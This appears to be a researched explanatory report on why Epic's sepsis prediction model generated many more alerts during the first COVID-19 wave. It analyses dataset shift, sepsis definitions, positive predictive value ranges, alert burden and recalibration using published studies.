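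A logistic regression assumes that each step up in an input adds the same amount to the log-odds. That may be roughly right over the range of blood pressures in the training data but badly wrong outside it. The experiment deliberately tested an extreme case, with two groups that hardly overlapped, whereas Epic's training data must have included many patients with fevers and fast breathing. The drop of 0.12 therefore shows that covariate shift can hurt such a model, but it can't be used to estimate what happened to v1.

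Gao and colleagues also tried to recover the lost performance by giving more weight to the training patients who most resembled the new ones. The best version raised the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.71, recovering about a third of the loss. When they changed only the share of patients with sepsis, from 46% to 56%, its AUROC hardly changed (0.809 and 0.806).

### Whether more sepsis could have doubled the alert rate

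Perhaps the model alerted more because more patients had sepsis. The results of Michigan's pre-pandemic test set a limit on this explanation. The share of patients who trigger an alert is

alert rate = sensitivity × P(Y) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P(Y))

Under label shift, the prevalence of sepsis, P(Y), can change, but P(X given Y) does not. Patients with and without sepsis score as they did before, so sensitivity stays at 33% and specificity at 83%. The table shows the results for several values of P(Y), and one row also assumes 100% sensitivity.

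| Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as before the pandemic | 33% | 18% |
| 13%, twice as many | 33% | 19% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 13%, with every case caught | 100% | 28% |

Doubling the amount of sepsis would have raised the alert rate by about one percentage point. Even if every patient had had sepsis, the alert rate would have been only 33%, less than double the original 18%. The effect is this small because v1 barely distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. It flagged 33% of the first group and 17% of the second, so replacing 100 patients without sepsis with 100 who have it adds only 16 alerts.

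These figures are per hospitalization, so a patient counts as flagged if the score reached 6 at any time during the stay. The 24-hospital study counted patients per day, and its alert rate rose from 9.4% to 20.5%. Nobody has published v1's sensitivity and specificity per patient-day, so the 33% limit does not apply directly to those rates. But the conclusion holds even under quite generous assumptions. Suppose 5% of patients had sepsis on a given day before the pandemic and the model flagged 60% of them. To match the old alert rate, it must also have flagged 6.7% of the other patients. Label shift could then raise the rate to 20.5% only if 26% of patients had sepsis on any given day, about five times the share before the pandemic.

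The limit is looser where the model raises fewer false alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, also with v1 and a threshold of 6. The alert appeared in 41% of visits with sepsis and 3.5% of visits without. Doubling the share of visits with sepsis would raise the alert rate from 4.9% to 6.3%. Sepsis would have to become about four and a half times as common to double the alert rate.

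Bacterial sepsis is unlikely to have increased that much. Vaughn and colleagues confirmed a bacterial infection on arrival in only 3.5% of the COVID-19 patients. The cancelled operations probably did make sepsis more common among the remaining patients. If none of the missing 35% would have had sepsis, the share of patients with it would have risen from 7% to about 10%. By the formula, that increase adds less than one percentage point to the alert rate.

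So the model's scores must have changed for patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both. If the share of hospitalizations with an alert doubled, as the daily alert rate did, better detection of sepsis can't fully explain the increase. Even if sepsis had become twice as common and the model had caught every case, only 28% of hospitalizations would have had an alert. The model must then also have flagged more patients without sepsis, unless sepsis became about three and a half times as common. That is more plausible if severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis.

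A fall in specificity would not prove concept shift, because very ill patients without sepsis score higher than healthy ones even when the meaning of every sign is unchanged. This may also be why the Epic model does worse in hospitals with sicker patients. Malcom reports a suggestion that sepsis is harder to distinguish from these patients' other problems.

### What a fever meant in April 2020

COVID-19 could have made fever a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with a fever before the pandemic, and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 more patients with a fever arrive, all with COVID-19, and 4 of them also have bacterial sepsis. The share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17% (34 of 200).

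The 4 in 100 is close to the 3.5% found in the Michigan hospitals. *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients* (Nori, Cowman and colleagues, 2020) also reports a bacterial or fungal infection in 152 of 4,267 patients (3.6%) at a New York hospital system between 1 March and 18 April 2020. Both figures count infections rather than sepsis, and both probably miss some infections. In the Michigan hospitals, staff took a blood culture from 62% of patients in the first three days but an airway sample from only 8%, partly for fear of spreading the virus. Even if 10 of the 100 new patients in the example had bacterial sepsis, the share would fall to 20%, and it would stay at 30% only if 30 of them did.

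Label shift cannot produce this result. Suppose the hospital also has 900 patients without a fever, of whom 20 have sepsis. Sepsis is then about as common once the pandemic begins (54 of 1,100 patients, or 4.9%) as it was before (50 of 1,000, or 5%). But the share of patients without sepsis who have a fever rises from 7% (70 of 950) to 16% (166 of 1,046). A fever now multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 4, down from about 8.

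A model with fixed coefficients keeps using the old factor. If it relied on fever alone, it would give all 200 patients a 30% risk and predict 60 cases instead of 34. It also could not rank the 100 patients without COVID-19 above the others, although their risk is more than seven times as high.

Now give a second model the result of each patient's COVID-19 test. For this model, the chance of sepsis in a patient with a fever is 30% without COVID-19 and 4% with it. Neither number has to change during the spring. The average across all feverish patients is

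P(sepsis given fever) = 30% × share without COVID-19 + 4% × share with COVID-19

As the share with COVID-19 goes from zero to a half, the average falls from 30% to 17%. The first model has no input for COVID-19, so for that model the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis has changed, which is concept shift. The second model has that input, so only the mix of inputs has changed, which is covariate shift. The patients and the hospital are the same in both cases, so whether the pandemic "altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis" depends partly on the model's other inputs.

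Nobody could have had the second model ready in March 2020. To learn the 4%, it would have needed COVID-19 patients in its training data, and Epic fitted v1 years earlier. It would also have needed prompt test results, but only 54% of the Michigan patients' tests came back within a day in March, compared with 85% in April. The 4% would also not hold throughout a hospital stay. Nori and colleagues found that cultures typically turned positive after six or seven days and that 74% of the patients with these infections had been on a ventilator, so a fever on a COVID-19 patient's eighth day in intensive care is more worrying than one on arrival.

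ESM v1 was somewhere between the two invented models. It used white-cell count as well as fever, and a normal count is a partial clue that a feverish patient has a virus. But its coefficients reflected how much a normal count had mattered before COVID-19, when fewer feverish patients had a viral infection.

Many COVID-19 patients did not have a fever. Huang, Furukawa and colleagues (2021), in *Bacterial coinfections with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, studied 277 patients in Los Angeles from April to July 2020. Among those who received antibiotics within 48 hours, 59% had a fever, compared with 41% of the others. A fast heart rate and fast breathing could raise the score of a patient with a normal temperature, and the same argument applies to these signs as to fever.

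Lyons and colleagues later found that the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, but this kind of shift could still have occurred. If COVID-19 added the same amount to the log-odds of everyone who had it, the ranking within each group would not change. But a COVID-19 patient with a low risk of bacterial sepsis could then score above a patient without COVID-19 who had a high risk, and many more patients would pass a fixed threshold.

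For v1 itself, concept shift is therefore likely, but no one has measured it. To do so, researchers would have to compare how often patients with the same score had sepsis before and during the first wave.

### Antibiotics as an input

Doctors also changed their prescribing, and v1 takes drugs into account. In the 38 Michigan hospitals, 57% of the patients received antibiotics on their first or second day. The figure was 67% for patients admitted in March and 47% for those admitted in April. These numbers leave out patients who received only azithromycin, which many of the hospitals then recommended as a treatment for COVID-19 itself. The *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health emergencies*, from the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America, cites studies in which 60% to 100% of COVID-19 patients received antibiotics on or soon after admission.

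Before the pandemic, an order for antibiotics often meant that a physician had seen signs of a bacterial infection, but in March 2020 it often meant that a patient had pneumonia and the test result had not arrived. In the Michigan sample, 47 of the 965 patients who received early antibiotics had a confirmed bacterial infection (4.9%), compared with 12 of the 740 who did not (1.6%). The order still helped to identify infected patients, since a confirmed infection was about three times as common among those treated. But physicians treated nearly 20 patients without a confirmed infection for each one who had it.

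An antibiotic order could push a patient over the alert threshold. Suppose a hypothetical COVID-19 patient starts at a risk of 2%. A fever and a fast heart rate each multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the risk to 4.4%. A normal white-cell count adds nothing. If an antibiotic order then multiplies the odds by 1.4, the risk reaches 6.0% and the alert goes off, although the patient's condition has not changed. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that fever and antibiotic orders often occurred together, since patients with a fever were more likely to receive antibiotics.

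Local prescribing habits would then have affected the score. The share of COVID-19 patients who received early antibiotics ranged from 27% to 84% between hospitals, so two patients with the same illness could have scored differently at different hospitals. This may be one reason alert rates varied among the 24 hospitals, though no study has checked. Standard sets of orders can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues point out that many models rely on particular laboratory orders, and that scores may rise artificially when staff routinely place those orders for everyone.

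It is hard to say how much antibiotic prescribing contributed to the surge in alerts. A change in prescribing habits alone does not fit the timing well, because COVID-19 patients admitted in April were less likely to receive antibiotics than those admitted in March, while alerts at the 24 hospitals kept rising through most of April. But the number of COVID-19 patients was also growing, so the total number on antibiotics may still have risen.

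### Two models whose shift researchers measured

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) followed a different model at the University of Michigan through the pandemic. The model estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. Like ESM v1, it is a penalized logistic regression that uses drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. They compared its results on 25,341 stays between July 2019 and June 2020 with those on 26,864 stays in the following twelve months, when it ran live but staff did not see its scores.

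The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767. Changes in patients and care are an obvious suspect, but the live system also drew its data from different databases than the earlier test. To separate the two causes, the researchers extracted the second year's data again in the old way, which gave an AUROC of 0.783. The loss therefore breaks down as

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

or 0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016. The first term is the effect of time, and it is a slight improvement. The second is the effect of the data system, and it accounts for the whole loss. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

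The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its calibration worsened, meaning that its estimated risks were further from the truth. Ötles and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.163 to 0.189. With the later data extracted in the old way, it was 0.186, so nearly all of the increase came from changes over time.

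The first of the two years includes March to June 2020, so comparing the years does not cleanly separate the periods before and during the pandemic. The researchers also looked at performance month by month and found that the model generally did better during the pandemic than before it. April 2020 was an exception, but it had few cases. The researchers suggest that gowns, gloves and isolation reduced the spread of the bacterium within the hospital, so most of the remaining cases were easier to predict.

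This result shows that a surge of COVID-19 patients does not necessarily make a hospital's models worse at ranking patients by risk. It is weaker evidence about sepsis models, because COVID-19 causes the fever and fast breathing that v1 associates with sepsis. COVID-19 does not cause a positive test for *C. difficile*, and only 17 of the *C. difficile* model's 8,070 inputs are vital signs.

The Veterans Health Administration's 90-day risk score is a second case. Its PPV among the top tenth of patients fell from 15.7% to 14.3% between December 2019 and December 2020. Most of the input changes that Kolla and colleagues detected between 2016 and 2020 came in 2020. They involved office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions and some vital signs and laboratory results, so there was clear covariate shift. The outcome, hospitalization or death, also fell from 3.13% to 2.97% of veterans.

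Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, it is possible to separate the effects:

PPV = sensitivity × P(Y) / 0.10

Sensitivity was 50.2% for the 2019 scores and 48.0% for the 2020 scores. If only the outcome's prevalence, P(Y), had changed, the PPV would have fallen to 14.9%. So a little over half of the decline in PPV came from the outcome becoming rarer, and the rest came from a drop in sensitivity that could be due to chance. The AUROC was stable, but calibration worsened among the patients at highest risk.

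The pandemic may not have caused all of the drift in this score. The PPV had already dropped from about 18% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for those of December 2019, a larger fall than in the following year. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so most of them came before the first wave. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted, the drift did not shrink. They did not measure concept shift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

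The veterans' score ranks patients against each other, so the share it flags stays at a tenth however ill they all become. ESM v1 compares each patient with a fixed threshold. The difference matters for staff because, when thousands of patients became more ill in the same few weeks, nothing in v1's design limited how many it could flag.

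## When a sepsis alert for a COVID-19 patient counts as false

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts at Michigan "spurious". They advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgment, and give the Michigan alerts as an example. So nurses and physicians there evidently disagreed with the warnings, but the letter does not explain what the disagreement was about.

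Suppose four patients on a COVID-19 ward all score 7 on the Epic Sepsis Model one morning in April 2020, and each score sets off the same alert. Ann has a fever and is breathing fast, but she needs no oxygen and her organs are working normally. Ben needs high-flow oxygen, and his kidneys are failing because of the virus. Carla has bacterial pneumonia as well as COVID-19 and has been on antibiotics for two days. Dan has been on a ventilator for a week, and nobody has noticed that bacteria from an intravenous line have entered his blood and begun to damage his organs.

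| Patient | Condition | Is the alert correct? | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No sepsis of any kind | No | No |
| Ben | Viral sepsis | Yes under Sepsis-3, no if only bacterial sepsis counts | Seldom, if staff already know how ill he is |
| Carla | Bacterial sepsis that staff are treating | Yes | No |
| Dan | Bacterial sepsis that nobody has noticed | Yes | Yes |

A nurse could reasonably call the first three alerts false alarms, although only Ann's is wrong under both definitions. Even hers could prove correct, because PPV also credits alerts for patients who develop sepsis later, and her lungs might fail in two days.

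Before the pandemic, the model already flagged many patients whose sepsis was treated in time. In Michigan's test of v1, it flagged 843 patients with sepsis. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, 183 of them had not received antibiotics within three hours of sepsis beginning, while the other 660 had. About one alert in eight was correct, but only about one in 38 was useful if we count just those 183 patients. The second figure is rough because early alerts may have prompted some of the timely treatment.

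### How many patients had viral sepsis

A COVID-19 patient can meet the Sepsis-3 definition through lung dysfunction alone, because the definition includes viral infections and a two-point rise in the SOFA score can come from one organ. SOFA gives two points when the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, falls below 300. A healthy person breathing room air has a ratio of about 450 (95 mmHg divided by 0.21). A COVID-19 patient with a pressure of 70 mmHg while breathing 32% oxygen has a ratio of 219, which meets the criterion even if the patient's kidneys and blood pressure are normal.

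Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed count in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*. They analysed 431,017 hospital stays between March 2020 and November 2022 at five hospitals of Mass General Brigham, one of the four health systems in the 24-hospital study. They counted a stay as viral sepsis when the patient had a positive COVID-19 test and signs of a failing organ within about two weeks, such as needing more oxygen than a simple nasal tube provides. Of the 23,276 COVID-19 stays, 6,558 (28%) met these criteria.

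To check the criteria, two physicians read the records of 200 randomly chosen COVID-19 patients and applied Sepsis-3 themselves. They found sepsis caused wholly or largely by the virus in 64 patients (32%). The computer criteria had picked up 91% of these patients and correctly ruled out 91% of the others.

Viral sepsis was most common in the first wave. Of the 29,615 stays at the five hospitals from March to May 2020, 1,469 involved viral sepsis and 2,204 involved presumed bacterial sepsis. Counting only presumed bacterial sepsis would have left out 40% of the sepsis cases. A third of the patients with viral sepsis died in hospital, compared with 14% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis.

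The paper does not give the share of first-wave COVID-19 patients who had viral sepsis. It may have been above 28%, because later waves included more people who were in hospital for something else and happened to test positive. Shappell and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 151 patient groups from early in the pandemic, which estimated that 78% of COVID-19 patients in intensive care and 33% of those on ordinary wards had sepsis. Those estimates are based on organ failure rates, which the studies measured in very different ways. In the Michigan sample that Vaughn and colleagues reviewed, 28% had a failing organ within two days of arrival. Around a third therefore seems a reasonable estimate for all first-wave inpatients with COVID-19. The share was probably higher among those who set off alerts, since v1 gives higher scores to sicker patients.

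Specialists disagreed about whether to call severe COVID-19 sepsis. In a 2021 press release from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), Greg Martin, president of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, stressed the importance of understanding it as viral sepsis. The American Medical Association's *Sepsis survival has lessons for severe COVID-19 care, recovery* describes an essay in which Hallie Prescott, a critical care physician at the University of Michigan, and a colleague from Pittsburgh wrote that sepsis from the coronavirus is much like sepsis from other causes. In a 2021 letter, Oxman instead argued for "less lumping and more splitting". One practical reason for splitting is that a shared name may encourage doctors to treat viral sepsis like bacterial sepsis, with antibiotics that do nothing against a virus.

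Epic's own researchers used the broad meaning. In *Sepsis Mortality Rates are Higher in Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19*, Little, Rubin-Miller and colleagues (2020) defined sepsis as organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection, without mentioning bacteria. They reported that COVID-19 inpatients were 22% more likely to develop sepsis than influenza inpatients in earlier seasons, and more than twice as likely to develop septic shock. Ben's alert is correct by their standard but false by that of Finlayson and colleagues, who wrote about "bacterial sepsis".

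### How many had a bacterial infection

The Michigan and New York studies found confirmed infections in 3.5% and 3.6% of COVID-19 inpatients, and the *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health emergencies* puts the share who arrived with a bacterial infection at 3.1% to 5.5%. Some hospitals found higher rates. *Infections and antimicrobial prescribing in patients hospitalized with coronavirus disease 2019* reports co-infection in 7.6% of about 330 first-wave patients and a later, secondary infection in 7.3%.

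All these figures depend on laboratory tests, which miss many infections. A Dutch team tried to address this in *Low frequency of community-acquired bacterial co-infection in patients hospitalized for COVID-19* by assessing symptoms, scans, blood tests and cultures together for 281 patients admitted between March and June 2020. They considered a bacterial infection of the lungs or airways probable in 3 patients (1.1%), possible in 35 (12.4%) and unlikely in 233 (82.9%). They could not classify the other 10.

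In the Massachusetts data, only 20% of the patients with presumed bacterial sepsis had a positive blood or sputum culture in their first two days. If tests missed bacterial infections just as often in COVID-19 patients, the 3.5% found in Michigan would imply a true rate of about 17%. That is probably too high, because some of the patients with presumed bacterial sepsis never had a bacterial infection. So perhaps 3% to 15% of first-wave patients arrived with a bacterial infection, and not all of those infections had led to sepsis.

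More infections developed later in the stay. Among the Massachusetts patients with viral sepsis, 6% had a positive sputum culture in the first two days and 19% had one at some point during their stay. For blood cultures, the share rose from 3% to 7%. An alert could be most useful for catching these later infections, and missing them could be dangerous. In the Michigan study, nearly half of the patients who arrived with a confirmed bacterial infection died in hospital, compared with 18% of the rest.

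But v1 was poorly suited to finding them. Dan's score may have been at least 6 since he arrived, because of his fever, fast heart rate and ventilator. The new infection might have raised it from 6 to 7, but on the eighth day, when the alert mattered, his nurse would see the same warning as on the previous seven.

### Why the usual response may not fit

Wong and colleagues cautioned that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use in spring 2020, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis for bacterial infections. Staff typically take blood cultures, start broad-spectrum antibiotics and give intravenous fluid. A common target for patients with low blood pressure is 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram man.

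Ben's cultures are worth taking because they might reveal a second infection. The antibiotics will not affect the virus, and they can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. The fluid could harm him, because injured lungs leak and extra fluid makes it harder for them to take up oxygen. He needs oxygen, close observation and perhaps a ventilator. In April 2020, no drug had yet been shown to reduce deaths from COVID-19.

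Several guidelines at the time nevertheless recommended starting antibiotics within one to four hours of admission if a COVID-19 patient met the criteria for sepsis or might have a bacterial infection. *Predictive model for bacterial co-infection in patients hospitalized for COVID-19* cites the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence for this advice. US hospitals had a further incentive to give antibiotics, because quality measures also require them immediately for suspected sepsis, according to a Harvard Medical School article on the Massachusetts study. A physician who gave Ben antibiotics in response to the alert was therefore acting in line with the guidance and quality measures.

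It was also a sensible precaution until his COVID-19 test came back. Among the 832 Michigan patients who received early antibiotics and got their test result before leaving hospital, 54% stopped the antibiotics within a day of the result. An alert on Ben's first evening might therefore have been some help, but the same alert on his third day would have shown his nurse orders that his physicians had already considered and dropped.

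A blood test for procalcitonin, a protein that tends to rise in bacterial infections, could help to tell Ben from Dan, though mainly by ruling out a bacterial infection. Of the Michigan patients with a very low level on arrival, 98.3% had no confirmed bacterial infection, but only 9.3% of those with a high level had one.

Alerting staff to viral sepsis may still be useful. Shappell, Klompas and Rhee pointed out in 2020 that describing severe COVID-19 as sepsis emphasizes the threat of death and the need for close observation. Such an alert could help on a general ward where a patient with an undiagnosed virus is getting worse, but staff on COVID-19 wards were already watching for patients to deteriorate.

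### How the definition changes the verdict

Researchers who test a sepsis model need a label, a rule that determines from the records which patients had sepsis. The share of COVID-19 patients with sepsis varies widely with the rule. Under the 1991 criteria, 74% of the Michigan sample had sepsis. Physicians who applied Sepsis-3 to the Massachusetts records found sepsis due to the virus in 32% of patients. *Clinical Outcomes and Hospital Resource Utilization Among Patients with Sepsis and COVID-19* reports a sepsis diagnosis in the billing records for 939,864 of an estimated 5.9 million US stays with COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, or 16%. The patient groups differ, so some of the variation is real, but most of it must come from the rules.

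Some sepsis labels also depend on what physicians did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts an "adult sepsis event" when a patient has a failing organ, a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, or fewer if the patient dies or leaves sooner. The culture does not have to be positive. Suppose two hospitals each have a patient like Ben. The first hospital gets his COVID-19 result overnight and stops his antibiotics on the second day. The second waits five days for the result and continues antibiotics in the meantime. Under the CDC's rule, only the second patient had sepsis, so the same alert would be false for the first. Michigan's pre-pandemic test used criteria of this kind. If the researchers had repeated it in spring 2020, the model's measured accuracy would have depended partly on how quickly the laboratory returned COVID-19 results.

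Dutta and colleagues measured how ESM v2's performance varied with the definition of sepsis by applying three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in 2024. Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases (AUROC 0.89), the CDC's rule 3,881 (0.85), and a rule based on Medicare's quality measure 2,366 (0.94). At every threshold, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was highest under Sepsis-3. If an alert flagged exactly the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, at most 41% of its warnings would be correct under the Medicare-based rule.

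### The range of possible accuracy

Nobody has published outcomes for the patients flagged in spring 2020, but it is possible to work out how far the PPV could have moved. At the 24 hospitals, alerts rose by 410 a day, from 953 to 1,363. If 12% of the earlier alerts were correct, as in Michigan's test, that makes about 114 correct alerts a day. If those continued and a fraction f of the extra alerts was correct, then

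PPV = (114 + 410 × f) / 1,363

| Share of extra alerts that were correct | Correct extra alerts a day | PPV of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% |
| 3.5%, the rate of confirmed bacterial infection in Michigan | 14 | 9% |
| 12%, as before | 49 | 12% |
| 32%, the rate of viral sepsis in the Massachusetts record review | 131 | 18% |
| Half | 205 | 23% |
| All | 410 | 38% |

The 43% rise in alerts is consistent with every row. The Michigan and Massachusetts rows rest on the assumptions that all the extra alerts came from COVID-19 patients and that those patients had sepsis as often as COVID-19 inpatients in general. Under those assumptions, the PPV fell if only bacterial sepsis counts and rose if viral sepsis counts too.

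The PPV was only 12% to begin with, so it would have risen if more than 12% of the extra alerts were correct. Staff could therefore have been right to call most of the extra alerts spurious even as the PPV improved. If 80% of them were wrong, the overall PPV would still have risen to about 14%. The number of false alerts could also have grown while the PPV improved. In the row where half of the extra alerts are correct, false alerts rise from 839 to 1,044 a day.

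The PPV could also have fallen below 8%. Some of the 953 earlier alerts came from surgical patients who were no longer there in April. If those patients would have triggered alerts as often as everyone else, only 622 of the earlier alerts would have remained, about 75 of them correct. If all 741 new alerts were false, the PPV would have been 5.5%.

One weakness in the calculation is that it mixes units. Michigan's 12% counts each hospitalization once, whereas the 953 counts each patient once for every day with an alert. The choice of unit can greatly change the PPV. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested ESM v2 on 31,951 hospitalizations. The PPV was 14.5% when they judged each hospitalization by its highest score before sepsis began, and 4% when they judged every score separately. A count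 per day, as in the 24-hospital study, lies somewhere between these two methods.

If v1's true starting PPV was 4% per day, it would have fallen to 2.8% if none of the extra alerts were correct and risen to 18% if half were. This range is lower, but the PPV would still have risen only if the extra alerts were correct more often than the old ones.

### Measurements from other alerts

Yan, Zipursky and colleagues (2022) tested how well a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department found children with septic shock and low blood pressure before and during the pandemic. The alert used a simple rule based on the SIRS criteria. Their paper, *Pediatric Emergency Department Sepsis Screening Tool Accuracy During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared 59,335 visits before the pandemic with 51,990 during it.

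| | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic | During: COVID-19 negative | During: COVID-19 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with an alert | 7.0% | 6.1% | – | – |
| Sensitivity | 74.1% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 60% |
| Specificity | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 4.1% | – | – |

Overall, the alert worked as well during the pandemic as before it and went off slightly less often, but it did worse in children with COVID-19. Among visits without septic shock, it gave a false alarm in 12.7% of those by COVID-19 patients and 5.8% of the others. Its sensitivity was also lower in children with COVID-19, but this is less certain because the published percentages imply only about ten cases of septic shock in that group.

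Both findings can be true because few of the children had COVID-19. An overall specificity of 94.0% implies that children with COVID-19 made up only about 3% of visits. Had they made up 30%, the overall false alarm rate would have been 7.9%, about a third higher than among children without the disease. The alert rate at the 24 hospitals more than doubled, so an effect of this size would not explain that increase. But adults admitted with COVID-19 were far sicker than most children who visit an emergency department, and v1 uses many more inputs than the children's alert did.

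No known study reports the Epic model's sensitivity, specificity or PPV separately for patients with and without COVID-19 in the first wave. The nine-hospital study by Lyons and colleagues comes closest, but it compares only how well v1 ranked patients in each group.

Singh and colleagues tested another proprietary Epic score, the Deterioration Index, on COVID-19 inpatients in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*. The index estimates the risk that a patient will get worse for any reason. It identified small groups at high and at low risk well, but its sensitivity was too low for it to be much use as an early warning. The researchers judged it by checking who went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died, so they did not have to decide whether anyone had sepsis.

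## Pausing, raising the threshold, recalibrating and retraining

Staff had to answer the extra alerts of spring 2020, whether or not the alerts were correct. Alert burden is the staff time and attention that alerts take, relative to what staff have available, so it can rise because there are more alerts or because staff have less time. A hospital can respond by pausing the alerts, raising the threshold, recalibrating the score or retraining the model. These measures address different problems, and a hospital that ran v1 could not carry out all four itself.

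### What an alert costs

The average hospital in the 24-hospital study went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. Nobody seems to have timed the responses, but if a nurse needs ten minutes per alert to read the chart, repeat the vital signs and call a physician if necessary, the daily total rose from 6.7 hours to 9.5. The average number of patients fell from 423 to 276, so the time per patient rose from just under one minute a day to just over two.

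The 17 extra alerts a day add little work when spread over a whole hospital, but they matter more if one person handles them all. Suppose one nurse has eight hours a day for sepsis alerts, enough to answer 48. Before the surge, the nurse answers all 40 daily alerts and, if 12% are correct, finds an average of 4.8 patients with sepsis a day. With 57 alerts, nine go unanswered. If the 17 extra alerts are all false and the nurse cannot tell which to skip, the average falls to 4.0. If the extra alerts are correct as often as the old ones, it rises to 5.8. False alerts can therefore keep staff from reaching patients with sepsis, even when staff take every alert seriously.

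A correct alert may not be worth answering either. Staff would spend ten minutes on the warning for Carla, whose physicians were already treating her pneumonia, and it would not change her care. By a rough count from Michigan's pre-pandemic test, one alert in 38 concerned a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time. At ten minutes an alert, staff would spend 6.3 hours for each such patient. A hospital might gladly accept that in an ordinary October. In April 2020, staff would have had to take those hours from the care of patients on ventilators, and the same hospital might have been willing to spend only four. The alerts would then no longer have been worth answering, although the model was as accurate as before. Singh told IHPI that even well-resourced hospitals have "a limit to the capacity to respond to model-driven alerts".

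Frequent alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or not at all because most of the alerts are false or redundant. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier research that found fatigue with alerts about diseases the physician already knew of. The v1 alert in Houston was often of this kind, since half of the alerts in visits with both sepsis and an alert came after the sepsis had begun.

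There is little direct evidence on how staff responded to v1. At one teaching hospital, staff answered perhaps 50% to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes, according to CAP Today. That figure doesn't establish fatigue, and the hospital partly attributed it to new staff arriving and moving around. To show that the surge caused fatigue, researchers would need response rates from before and during it, but the 24-hospital study counted only alerts. Fatigue could still have a large effect. If staff answer 60% of 40 daily alerts, they answer 24. If the number of alerts rises to 57 and the response rate drops below 42%, they answer fewer than before.

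### What each response changes

| Response | What changes | Problem it can repair | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Staff stop seeing alerts | Burden, completely | The model's accuracy; staff also lose the correct alerts |
| Higher threshold | Only patients with higher scores set off an alert | Too many alerts | The scores and the order of patients; more sepsis goes unflagged |
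| Recalibration | A formula converts each old score into a new one | Estimated risks that are too high or too low | The order of patients |
| Retraining | The model gets new weights, sometimes for new inputs | Signs that now mean something different | Burden, unless the new model needs fewer alerts to find the same cases |

A hospital can pause the alerts without knowing what has gone wrong. To raise the threshold, it needs at least the recent scores, so that it can count how many patients would still set off an alert. Recalibration and retraining also require recent outcomes, and retraining requires a great many.

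Finlayson and colleagues match remedies to causes in a similar way. When a disease has become more or less common, they recommend recalibrating the model, and retraining it if necessary. This recommendation fits label shift, which a single constant can correct. For new diseases and other unexpected events, they list temporary deactivation and retraining, with the choice depending on the specific cause. Michigan's committee had to choose before anyone had established the cause.

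### Why recalibration could not have fixed the alert

The usual way to recalibrate a logistic model is to fit two numbers, a and b, to recent patients whose outcomes are known:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If the model overestimates everyone's odds by the same factor, a is negative and b stays near 1. If b is far from 1, the old scores are too spread out or too close together, and the model's weights may no longer fit the data.

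As long as b is positive, a patient who scored higher than another before recalibration still does so afterwards. The same is true of any rising function g. An alert with threshold t goes off when

g(score) ≥ t, which is the same as score ≥ g⁻¹(t)

where g⁻¹ converts a new score back into the old one. The recalibrated alert therefore flags exactly the patients whom the old score would flag at a different threshold.

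Suppose a hospital found in May 2020 that v1's odds of sepsis were twice as high as they should be, so the hospital halved them and kept the threshold at 6. A patient who used to score 6 would now score 3.1 and no longer set off an alert. To reach 6 on the new scale, a patient would need an old score of 11.3. If the hospital had instead left the score alone and raised the threshold to 11.3, its nurses would have seen the same alerts at the same times.

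Recalibration is still useful when people read the score as a probability. A physician who weighs a 6% risk of sepsis against the harm of antibiotics needs that figure to be accurate. Recent outcomes also help a hospital choose a sensible threshold. But a nurse at Michigan saw only whether there was a warning, and moving the threshold could change the warnings in any way that recalibration could.

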